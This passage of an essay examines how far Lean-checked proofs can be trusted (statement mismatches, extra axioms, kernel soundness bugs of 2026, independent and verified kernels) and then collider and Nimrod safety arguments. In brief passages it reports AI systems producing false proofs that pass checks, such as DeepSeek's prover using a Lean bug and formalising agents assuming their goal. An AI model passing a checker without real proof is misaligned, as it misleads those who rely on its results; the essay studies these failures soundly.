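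The Lean statement can also be correct but weaker than the paper's theorem. This happened with some of the roughly 38 OpenAI theorems whose Lean code doesn't state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers even that impressive, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the whole conjecture. But a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think it did. Avigad and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's written and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways.

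Smaller projects have the same problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the AI agents that write a website asked Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. After repairs to two files that no longer compiled, every kernel that came with Lean accepted all 26. Yet in thirteen places the text on the pages went beyond what the files proved. The agents found these places by comparing each claim with the Lean statement and its definitions, which a kernel cannot do.

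For some theorems, comparing the Lean statement with the original takes a lot of reading. Stating the Hodge conjecture, for example, needs 10,000 or more extra lines, and a mistake in any of them could change the statement's meaning. The mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out another difficulty in a discussion that Rute (2025) started with *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. An average referee would have to decide alone whether the Lean version of an ordinary lemma in a preprint matches the original, whereas the community can agree on a formal statement of a famous conjecture before anyone has a proof.

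Even when the Lean statement matches the written theorem, Lean may have checked a different proof from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish between finding any Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem and faithfully translating a whole paper, including its proofs. An AI system can do the first, easier task by changing the argument until Lean accepts it, so success is little evidence that the written proof is correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given computer program will stop, which no computer can do. No tool can therefore translate every possible text correctly, but this doesn't prevent a person from checking a particular statement.

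### Added axioms and placeholders

Buzzard's second question can be hard to answer, because a large proof can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, in case the code deleted his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

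Code that compiles may still assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean's logic has three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an object from any type that has one, and the third lets it treat related objects as equal. An author can add more axioms, even false ones. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean then compiles the file with a warning and treats the unproved statement as an axiom.

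The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including those it inherits from earlier theorems. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, the list should contain only the three standard axioms. Anything else needs an explanation. For instance, some proofs run a compiled program to do a calculation, and the list then shows that they rely on Lean's compiler. The company Harmonic used such calculations in its 2025 solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, checked each one by hand and decided they were fine.

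Listing the axioms would have caught some false proofs that the AI company DeepSeek included in a 2025 paper on its Prover V2 model. The proofs used a bug in an old version of Lean. When a command that searches for a suitable theorem failed, it sometimes filled the gap with `sorry` and gave no warning. The files appeared complete until a reader, Wang Jingting, noticed some of the proofs were wrong.

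A list of axioms can also be incomplete. Lean lets users write programs that build proofs, and in 2023 Jannis Limperg used one to create a proof of `False` that the list didn't reveal. Lean also has a debugging option that switches the kernel off. To catch tricks like these, users can run the stored proofs through a kernel again after Lean finishes compiling.

Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* compares these checks on six faulty files, all of which compile. The last column shows the results for nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Sonny set it to allow only the three standard axioms.

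| What the file does | List of axioms | Official kernel, run again | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $2+2=5$ as an axiom | Shows the added axiom | Accepts | Rejects |
| Uses a placeholder to prove $2+2=5$ | Shows the placeholder | Accepts | Rejects |
| Switches off the kernel and proves $2+2=5$ | Shows nothing wrong | Rejects | Stops with an error |
| Proves $2+2=5$ in a system whose only number is 0 | Shows nothing wrong | Accepts | Accepts |
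| Changes the plus sign so that it adds an extra 1 | Shows nothing wrong | Accepts | Accepts |
| Defines "prime" so that 1 is prime | Shows nothing wrong | Accepts | Accepts |

The last three files contain valid proofs of misleading statements. In a system whose only number is 0, for example, 2, 4 and 5 are all names for 0, so $2+2=5$ is true there. Checking these files with more kernels would not help, because the proofs contain no errors.

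Code that runs while Lean compiles a proof can also interfere with Lean itself. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem with the blue ticks that Lean's editor displays beside a checked theorem. The bug behind it was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel. When a program asked for a piece with extremely large limits, Lean could keep using memory it had already released. The security firm found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of reviewing code.

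Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs that might be dishonest, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator compiles the proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks it with a kernel outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the proof proves the statement in the trusted file. Comparator therefore rejects a proof of a different theorem, but the person who wrote the trusted file could still have stated the theorem incorrectly.

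### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

Comparator could not have stopped a false Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, which Ramana Kumar published on 25 July 2026. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The "disproof" had no placeholders, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

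Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The fault was in how the kernel handled new types. A user can define a type by listing the ways to build its objects. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle this, the kernel makes a copy of the list type just for trees. If a type had a parameter that its objects never mentioned, the copy left that parameter out, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. Someone could supply an expression of the wrong type and use it to prove `False`.

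Lean's front end checks these parameters, so an attacker needs a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting such programs. De Moura thought this would not solve the problem, because an attacker could also write the compiled file directly. The kernel has to reject bad definitions without help from the rest of Lean.

A few days before Kumar's disproof appeared, the developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). After the disproof, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found several more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and for another possible soundness bug. Only two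 of them could get past comparator when it used the official kernel alone.

De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three more ways to prove `False`, all of which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models:

- The kernel's test for equality can miss that two expressions are equal, so it may match $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$ but not $A$ with $C$. Its record of past answers grouped all three together, which made later answers depend on earlier questions. A specially written definition could exploit this.
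- In one situation the kernel should have rejected an expression but only concluded that it was not a statement, and then skipped a safeguard. Nanoda had the same fault.
- Lean counts how often a program refers to each object, so that it knows when to release the memory. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make this counter overflow and corrupt the official kernel.

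These faults were unlikely to cause errors in proofs written in good faith. All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, and Kumar's is the only published proof that de Moura identifies as using a kernel bug. The faults matter most for people who receive proofs from strangers or AI systems.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky. This is reassuring about deliberate attacks, but DeepSeek's false proofs show that an AI system can use a bug without being asked. That bug was in the front end and much easier to stumble on. The agents that formalised the replacement for Vidick's theorem also sometimes assumed what they were supposed to prove, which can happen without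 a bug in Lean.

### Rechecking with several kernels

Kumar's disproof passed two kernels, the official one and Nanoda. A proof that passes two separately written kernels should be safer, because the people who wrote them should make different mistakes. In this case, the official kernel skipped a check. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug in how it handled one kind of expression. The disproof put that kind of expression in the place that the official kernel never inspected.

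Someone had reported the bug in nanoda, and nanoda's developers had fixed it, a week before the report on the official kernel. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report on nanoda. Either way, someone looking for a proof that passes both checks can find one that exploits both bugs, even though a proof would almost never do so by chance. De Moura concludes that checking proofs with a second, independent kernel still works, provided both kernels are up to date.

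A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug for a simpler reason. Its code for defining types was translated from the official kernel's, so it lacked the same check. This was a common-cause error, like the one in Whaples's proof of Grunwald's theorem.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that independent kernels are not worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that the original kernel had missed. Isabelle protects its kernel by allowing only a small set of trusted operations to create theorems, so it doesn't need to store complete proofs for a second program to check. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

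His point was fair at the time, but counterexamples appeared in August and September. Nanoda caught all the bugs that Selsam reported first, and later caught two working attacks that an OpenAI agent built from the fault in the equality test. These were deliberate tests, not published false theorems. Nanoda also missed one of the September faults, so a second kernel helps but isn't reliable enough to be conclusive.

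### A kernel with a consistency proof

Programmers can keep finding and fixing bugs, but they can never be sure they have found the last one. Breitner wanted a kernel with a proof that it would never accept a false statement. At the end of July he asked Claude to write a checker that would justify every step as it went. It was too slow, and he abandoned it. Claude then wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and proved once and for all that it is consistent, with Breitner supervising closely. By mid-October con-leche was included with Lean.

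De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the consistency proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type to a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The proof covers the kernel's code as well as its logic, so it rules out the kind of programming mistake that Kumar exploited.

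The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians would accept this one, since they already use set theory as a foundation.

People who use con-leche also have to rely on the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof. If that proof exploited a bug in the official kernel, it would not establish consistency. This reliance is limited because the official kernel only has to be right about one fixed proof, which other kernels can recheck, and con-leche can then check everything else. Some risk remains, especially because an AI model wrote the proof.

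The consistency proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both programs in the same way, but a mistake in the method or in its consistency proof could affect both.

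Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and it executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. A single command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs it together with con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and two versions of the official kernel.

Even a consistent kernel would accept the last three files in Sonny's table, because their proofs are valid.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

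Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis was a good test of Buzzard's questions. It existed only as Lean code that no referee could realistically read, so asking those questions was the only practical way to check it.

The statement was the easiest part, at least for the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which the generalised one includes. In Mathlib it amounts to this:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

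Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that the negative even numbers are zeros of the zeta function. The function is infinite at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it one there by convention. The condition $s\neq1$ keeps the truth of the hypothesis from depending on that arbitrary choice.

In Rute's discussion, almost a year before the proof, the mathematician Elliot Glazer said he thought people had already examined this statement thoroughly. He imagined a website where anyone could paste in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and check whether it compiled and used only standard axioms. The statement was older than the proof, which mattered because an author who writes both can make a mistake in the statement that happens to make the proof easier.

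To guard against a kernel bug, the people who rushed to check Alpöge's code used con-leche, a kernel that was only weeks old and came with its own consistency proof. Getting a false proof past it would have been much harder than what Kumar's disproof did in July.

### One wrong definition in a shared library

Nearly all formal proofs import definitions and theorems from a shared library, such as Mathlib, where human experts check contributions carefully, or Tau Ceti, which is written by AI. A wrong definition in a library affects every result that uses it, and the kernel will still accept those results.

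Sonny's faulty definition of a prime leaves out the requirement that a prime is at least 2, so it counts 1 as prime. One of the first theorems in number theory is that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Under the faulty definition, this is trivial because 1 divides every number. A library could contain the theorem, correctly worded and with a valid proof, but the theorem would be useless to anyone who needed a real prime factor.

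If a definition of "prime" mistakenly included 1, someone would probably notice when they tried to use it. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying any list of primes together, adding 1, and taking a prime factor of the result. That factor can't be on the list, since dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. If 1 counts as a prime, the factor may be 1, which may already be on the list, so the argument fails and Lean won't accept it.

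Library authors therefore prove basic facts about a new definition before relying on it. The formalisation expert Joseph Myers said in Rute's discussion that some definitions might need more of these facts before Mathlib could accept them. A definition that many people use for different purposes gets many such tests. If an AI system writes a definition for a single theorem, the proof of that theorem may be almost the only evidence that the definition is correct, as with the definitions of the sporadic groups in Axiom's classification.

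Lean makes these errors much easier to trace than errors in papers. When someone corrects a definition, the developers can recompile the library to find every proof that no longer works. The proofs that still compile are now about the corrected definition. Severi's readers had to rework whole papers to find out which results depended on his false assumption. But recompiling only checks proofs inside the library, so it won't alert a mathematician who has cited an affected theorem in an ordinary paper.

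Library changes can also have unintended effects. When Artificial Wasteland tried its unchanged files with Lean 4.36.0, eight theorems relied on an axiom that they hadn't used before. Lean had lost a built-in fact about the natural numbers, so it found a different proof, which used the axiom that picks an object from a type. The theorems were still correct, since the axiom is standard, but they now used it despite the website's assurance that they didn't need it. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for rechecking the proofs had specified a version of Lean.

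The new proofs are harder to recheck because they are so large. De Moura puts Mathlib at 2.5 million lines and Tau Ceti at over 3 million. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million. At con-leche's speed on Mathlib, checking 50 million lines would take little more than half an hour, if the time grew in proportion to the number of lines.

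But before an independent kernel can start checking, Lean has to export the whole development in a format the kernel can read. De Moura says this approach does not scale to developments of this size. His team is working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed. Until those exist, fewer people will be able to check the largest proofs for themselves. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried. Some Lean users are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, 400 times the size of Mathlib.

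## Two accepted safety arguments: particle colliders and the Nimrod aircraft

A proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but some assumptions in a safety argument describe a machine or the laws of physics, and software can't check whether those are true. Physicists have used such arguments to conclude that particle colliders won't destroy the Earth, and engineers used one to conclude that the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, was safe to fly. Two researchers found a flaw in the collider argument in 2005 and repaired it before it did any harm. The flaws in the Nimrod argument were found only after an aircraft caught fire in 2006 and all 14 people on board died.

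### Allowing for a flawed argument

Gwern Branwen asked in his essay how far we can trust a very low estimate of risk when the argument behind it may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to include that possibility in the estimate.

Let $X$ mean that a disaster happens and $A$ that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so

$$P(X)=P(X\text{ and }A)+P(X\text{ and not }A).$$

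The probability of two things both happening is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

The argument gives only $P(X\mid A)$, the risk if it is sound. Take the earlier example of an experiment with a stated risk of one in a billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, then

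$$P(X)=10^{-9}\times0.999+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-6}.$$

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation to give one in a trillion, or even zero, would hardly change the total.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as Kempe's did. $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$ allows for this because it is the risk of $X$ if we cannot rely on the argument, and that risk may be small.

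The one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is an example, but Ord and colleagues think it may be too low. They cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physicists may make fewer serious mistakes than biomedical researchers.

Flaws can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a model of where the asteroid and other important bodies are, and a calculation of their paths. If $T$, $M$ and $C$ mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

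$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C).$$

This assumes that mistakes in the calculation have nothing to do with the quality of the theory or model.

Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb had the right theory, but their model left out lithium-7's contribution, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error in which one program gave results in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

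A proof assistant could bring $P(C)$ close to 1, but it would not have helped Kelvin or the bomb's designers.

Engineers had already seen the need to include doubt about the argument itself. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* that assessing a risk properly requires putting a number on one's confidence in the safety case.

### How the collider argument changed

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the collider disputes, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed fears about black holes and called another possible disaster, involving strangelets, "not plausible". The media then asked even more questions.

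A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. In theory, one could turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter until it had converted the whole Earth. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety review by Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and a fourth physicist, explains that a disaster would require four things: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps would have to last long enough to do damage, a collision would have to produce one, and that lump would have to be negatively charged, since nuclei repel a positive one. Experts considered each of these unlikely.

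The review also used evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Over five billion years, about $10^{28}$ iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on the Moon with at least as much energy as an earlier Brookhaven accelerator could supply, and these collisions have not destroyed the Moon.

However, when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast and may break up in further collisions. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be slow. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in space, which sometimes leave slow products. Stars would eventually absorb any strangelets made this way and explode, much like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so the three physicists could calculate that the risk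 was at most two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

Jaffe and colleagues described a case that this limit does not cover. A strangelet that decayed after a tiny fraction of a second would never reach a star, but if it were made at RHIC, it might have time to start converting the matter around it. Their argument relied mainly on established physics rather than on the limits from cosmic rays, and they wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

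The limit of two in a billion also came from an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The risk from a faulty argument would then exceed the stated limit unless $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, was below about one in 1.5 million. In 2004 Adrian Kent pointed out that different versions of the paper, and Brookhaven's own report, had misstated some of the probabilities.

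The following year Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a deeper flaw. Even if natural collisions often destroyed planets, anyone studying the question would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The flaw is worst for another feared disaster, vacuum decay, in which a collision creates a bubble of lower-energy space that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. Nobody could have survived to observe such a bubble, but Jaffe and colleagues had put the probability of vacuum decay below $2\times10^{-36}$ because we had survived about $10^{47}$ similar collisions close enough to have affected us.

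Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live early in the universe's history, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that by then RHIC had operated for five years without any expert noticing the flaw.

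In 2008 CERN was preparing to start a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues estimated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that cosmic rays had already caused the equivalent of the LHC's entire programme of collisions about 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun.

A record of $n$ harmless trials makes any risk of disaster much above $3/n$ per trial implausible. If each trial has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster, the chance of $n$ trials without one is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p=3/n$. The Earth's record gives a limit of three in 100,000 for the LHC's whole programme. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, that still allows about 200,000 expected deaths. The Sun's record reduces the number to about 20. Ellis and colleagues counted $10^{31}$ equivalent programmes across all the stars in the visible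 universe, which makes the limit negligible. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection also largely doesn't apply to the record of other stars if a disaster would destroy only one star at a time, because we would still be here to notice.

Black holes needed a separate argument because a neutral one made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one made at the LHC could stay inside it. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano approached the problem in stages, first arguing that any black hole the LHC could make would decay almost immediately.

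They then considered what would happen if black holes didn't decay. Black holes normally lose their charge through a process that relies on much the same physics as their decay, so without decay they would probably stay charged. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays, with no visible effect.

Finally, they supposed that both arguments failed and that the black holes were stable and neutral. Some would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before the end of its natural life. Any that could grow faster would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, yet astronomers see old stars of both kinds.

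Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford. A probability that small adds practically nothing to the total risk, which depends on the chance that the physics or the reasoning is wrong.

### How likely is disaster if the argument is wrong?

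Ord and colleagues consider several objections to their method. One is that a flaw might mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. That is possible, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another is that the method could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so holding it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it.

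Their own argument could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that in that case we should accept the original one-in-a-billion figure. The combined estimate is then $0.9\times10^{-9}+0.1\times10^{-6}$, or about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the original figure.

$P(X\mid\text{not }A)$ is much harder to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the total risk must then be below $1.5\times10^{-7}$. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality were flawed, $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$ would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that assuming such a low value without a substantial argument was too bold, and concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word on its safety.

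But there are reasons to think the value is much lower. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the assumptions under which the cosmic-ray limits fail don't make dangerous strangelets any easier to produce. If a limit fails, we lose some evidence of safety, but everything else we know about strangelets still applies.

The forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives an example in which doubt about the argument doesn't change the probability. Suppose Bob has one of 100 million lottery tickets. We may be wrong about how the lottery works, and it may even be rigged. But we have no more reason to think it favors Bob than anyone else, so his chance is still one in 100 million. We have no similar symmetry from which to work out a collider's risk if the safety argument fails.

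The definition of a flaw also matters. If it includes every misprint, $P(\text{not }A)$ is high but $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$ is tiny, because most misprints don't affect the conclusion. If it includes only fatal errors, the reverse is true. Either definition can work, but counting all flaws and then treating each as fatal exaggerates the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom's discovery shows that experts can miss a serious flaw, but their repaired argument still gave a very low risk.

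*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities. Risk managers often have only imprecise and disputed judgements from experts, and waiting for better ones is also a decision.

The formula is a reliable guide to what further work would help, even though it can't give a trustworthy final number for the LHC. Physicists gain almost nothing by reducing an estimate from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-40}$, and much more by asking what would happen if their main argument failed, as Giddings and Mangano did.

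### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, had just refuelled in the air over Afghanistan when a fire started in its lower fuselage. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguisher.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident's wider causes for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the design flaws to the original aircraft of about 1969 and to changes in about 1979 and 1989. The safety case was the best chance to find them. Preparing it took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.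 Haddon-Cave concluded that if people had prepared it with proper care, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

BAE Systems, which had inherited the Nimrod's design, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot pipe, was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

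The customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed it off, although its representatives had not read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

Three organisations had apparently agreed that the aircraft was safe, but two had relied on an analysis that the third had not finished. The Nimrod's crews and engineers could have provided a real check. But according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), none of those at its home base had helped to prepare the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

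They would probably have noticed some of the safety case's mistakes. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that the safety case treated insulation on the hot pipes as protection against fire, but the insulation had gaps, was missing from some sections, and was in poor condition in places. The safety case also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 the working fleet had about one such leak every fortnight. If the figure was for a whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have to fly day and night to produce that many leaks.

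Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In terms of the formula, people assumed that $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$ was low, so mistakes in the safety case didn't seem to matter much. The assumption was a common-cause error because it made all three organisations less likely to check.

Like the cosmic-ray argument, this belief relied on a record of survival, but the Nimrod's record was far weaker. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting a rate of one in a million would take three million flying hours without a leak, and the Nimrod had leaked repeatedly. Conditions had also changed, because the aircraft were ageing and the RAF was using them more heavily. In November 2004 a hot-air pipe ruptured on another Nimrod. Physicists had asked whether natural collisions were enough like those in a collider, but the people responsible for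 the Nimrod's safety case gave less attention to whether the aircraft's past was still a good guide.

The Ministry had also weakened its own checks. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes how the Ministry's logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20% while supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 1998 a review team warned that falling resources and rising demands threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The project team's leader felt "abandoned" after the Ministry removed a level of management above him.

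Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them. He recommended that the Ministry write its own instead of outsourcing them, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review*, a statement that December, that the Ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged failings in how the company had applied its own procedures.

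### When a second argument adds confidence

Engineers sometimes support a safety claim with two arguments, such as one from testing a system and one from analysing its design. They call this a multi-legged argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, relate it to the old idea that two heads are better than one. The probability that both legs are flawed is

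$$P(\text{not }A_1)\,P(\text{not }A_2\mid\text{not }A_1).$$

If two legs each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both legs depend on an assumption that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least one in 10,000. Adding more legs that share the assumption can't bring the chance that all of them are flawed below that.

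Some systems run two or more separately designed versions of a program in case one fails. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, rejects claims that the versions fail independently as "not believable".

Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on formal verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt to a third. But they found other cases where a second leg that entirely supported the claim reduced confidence in it.

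In an invented example of how this can happen, engineers check 10,000 systems, half of them safe. For 1,000 of the systems, 500 safe and 500 unsafe, the specification is so loose that any system meets it. The other 9,000 have good specifications. The engineers test every system against its specification, then review its design against the same specification.

| | Good specification, safe | Good specification, unsafe | Loose specification, safe | Loose specification, unsafe | Share safe |
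|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 4,500 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Pass the tests | 4,050 | 450 | 500 | 500 | 83% |
| Also get a perfect review | 810 | 9 | 500 | 500 | 72% |

Reviewers find something to criticise in 80% of safe systems and 98% of unsafe ones when the specification is good, but never when it is loose. A perfect review therefore suggests that the specification may be too loose, in which case the test results are worthless too. If the engineers skipped the tests, however, a perfect review would be evidence that a system is safe. Assuming the same proportions of safe and unsafe systems got perfect reviews, about 70% of the systems that did so would be safe, compared with 50% of all systems.

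Giddings and Mangano allowed for dependence between the legs of their black-hole argument. They supposed that black holes did not decay and asked what else would then have to be true, which is how one would try to estimate $P(\text{not }A_2\mid\text{not }A_1)$. The legs still share some physics, and the same two people wrote all of them, so a mistake in their understanding could affect more than one.

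Littlewood's 2000 paper offers another way to reduce dependence, which is to give a complicated system a backup so simple that it may have no design faults. Suppose engineers know that the main system fails once in 1,000 demands, and a proof makes them 99% sure that the backup's design is perfect. The two fail together only if the main system fails and the backup has a fault. Whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so the engineers can multiply the probabilities to get a chance of at most one in 100,000 that both fail on a given demand. They don't have to assume that two imperfect systems fail independently, but the 99% is only as reliable as the proof and the specification behind it.

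More recent methods for assessing safety cases, which some AI developers also write, combine probabilities with other checks. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a case's logic, probabilities and remaining risks, and examine the arguments against it. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that one team of experts assess the risk, that another try to show the danger is real, and that each then criticise the other's work. On the Nimrod, the second team could have started with the hazards BAE Systems had left open.

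## Mathematical safety arguments for AI systems

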